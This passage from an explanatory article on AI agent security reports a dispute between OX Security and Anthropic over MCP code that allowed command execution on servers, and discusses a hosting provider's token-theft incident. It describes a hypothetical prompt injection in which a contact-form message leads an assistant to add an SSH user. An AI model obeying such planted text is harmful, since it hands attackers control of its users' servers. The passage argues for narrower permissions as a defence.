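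People also disagree about who should fix such problems. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* reports that in April 2026 the security company OX Security blamed MCP's official code for allowing attackers to run commands on servers. Anthropic replied that the user had to approve the change in question and that developers were responsible for securing their own code. OX Security answered that tens of thousands of developers could not each be expected to discover the same problem. Both have a point, but unlike a warning in the documentation, a fix in shared code protects developers who have never heard of the problem.

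Mittwald's published account fits the first view better. The attacker read tokens from a server, and there is no sign that anyone deceived a customer's assistant. AI may still have contributed to the damage indirectly, because assistants give agencies a reason to grant wide rights. Narrower rights would also help against prompt injection. If the assistant's token only allowed it to read the bakery's enquiries, the message in the contact form could not make it add an SSH user.
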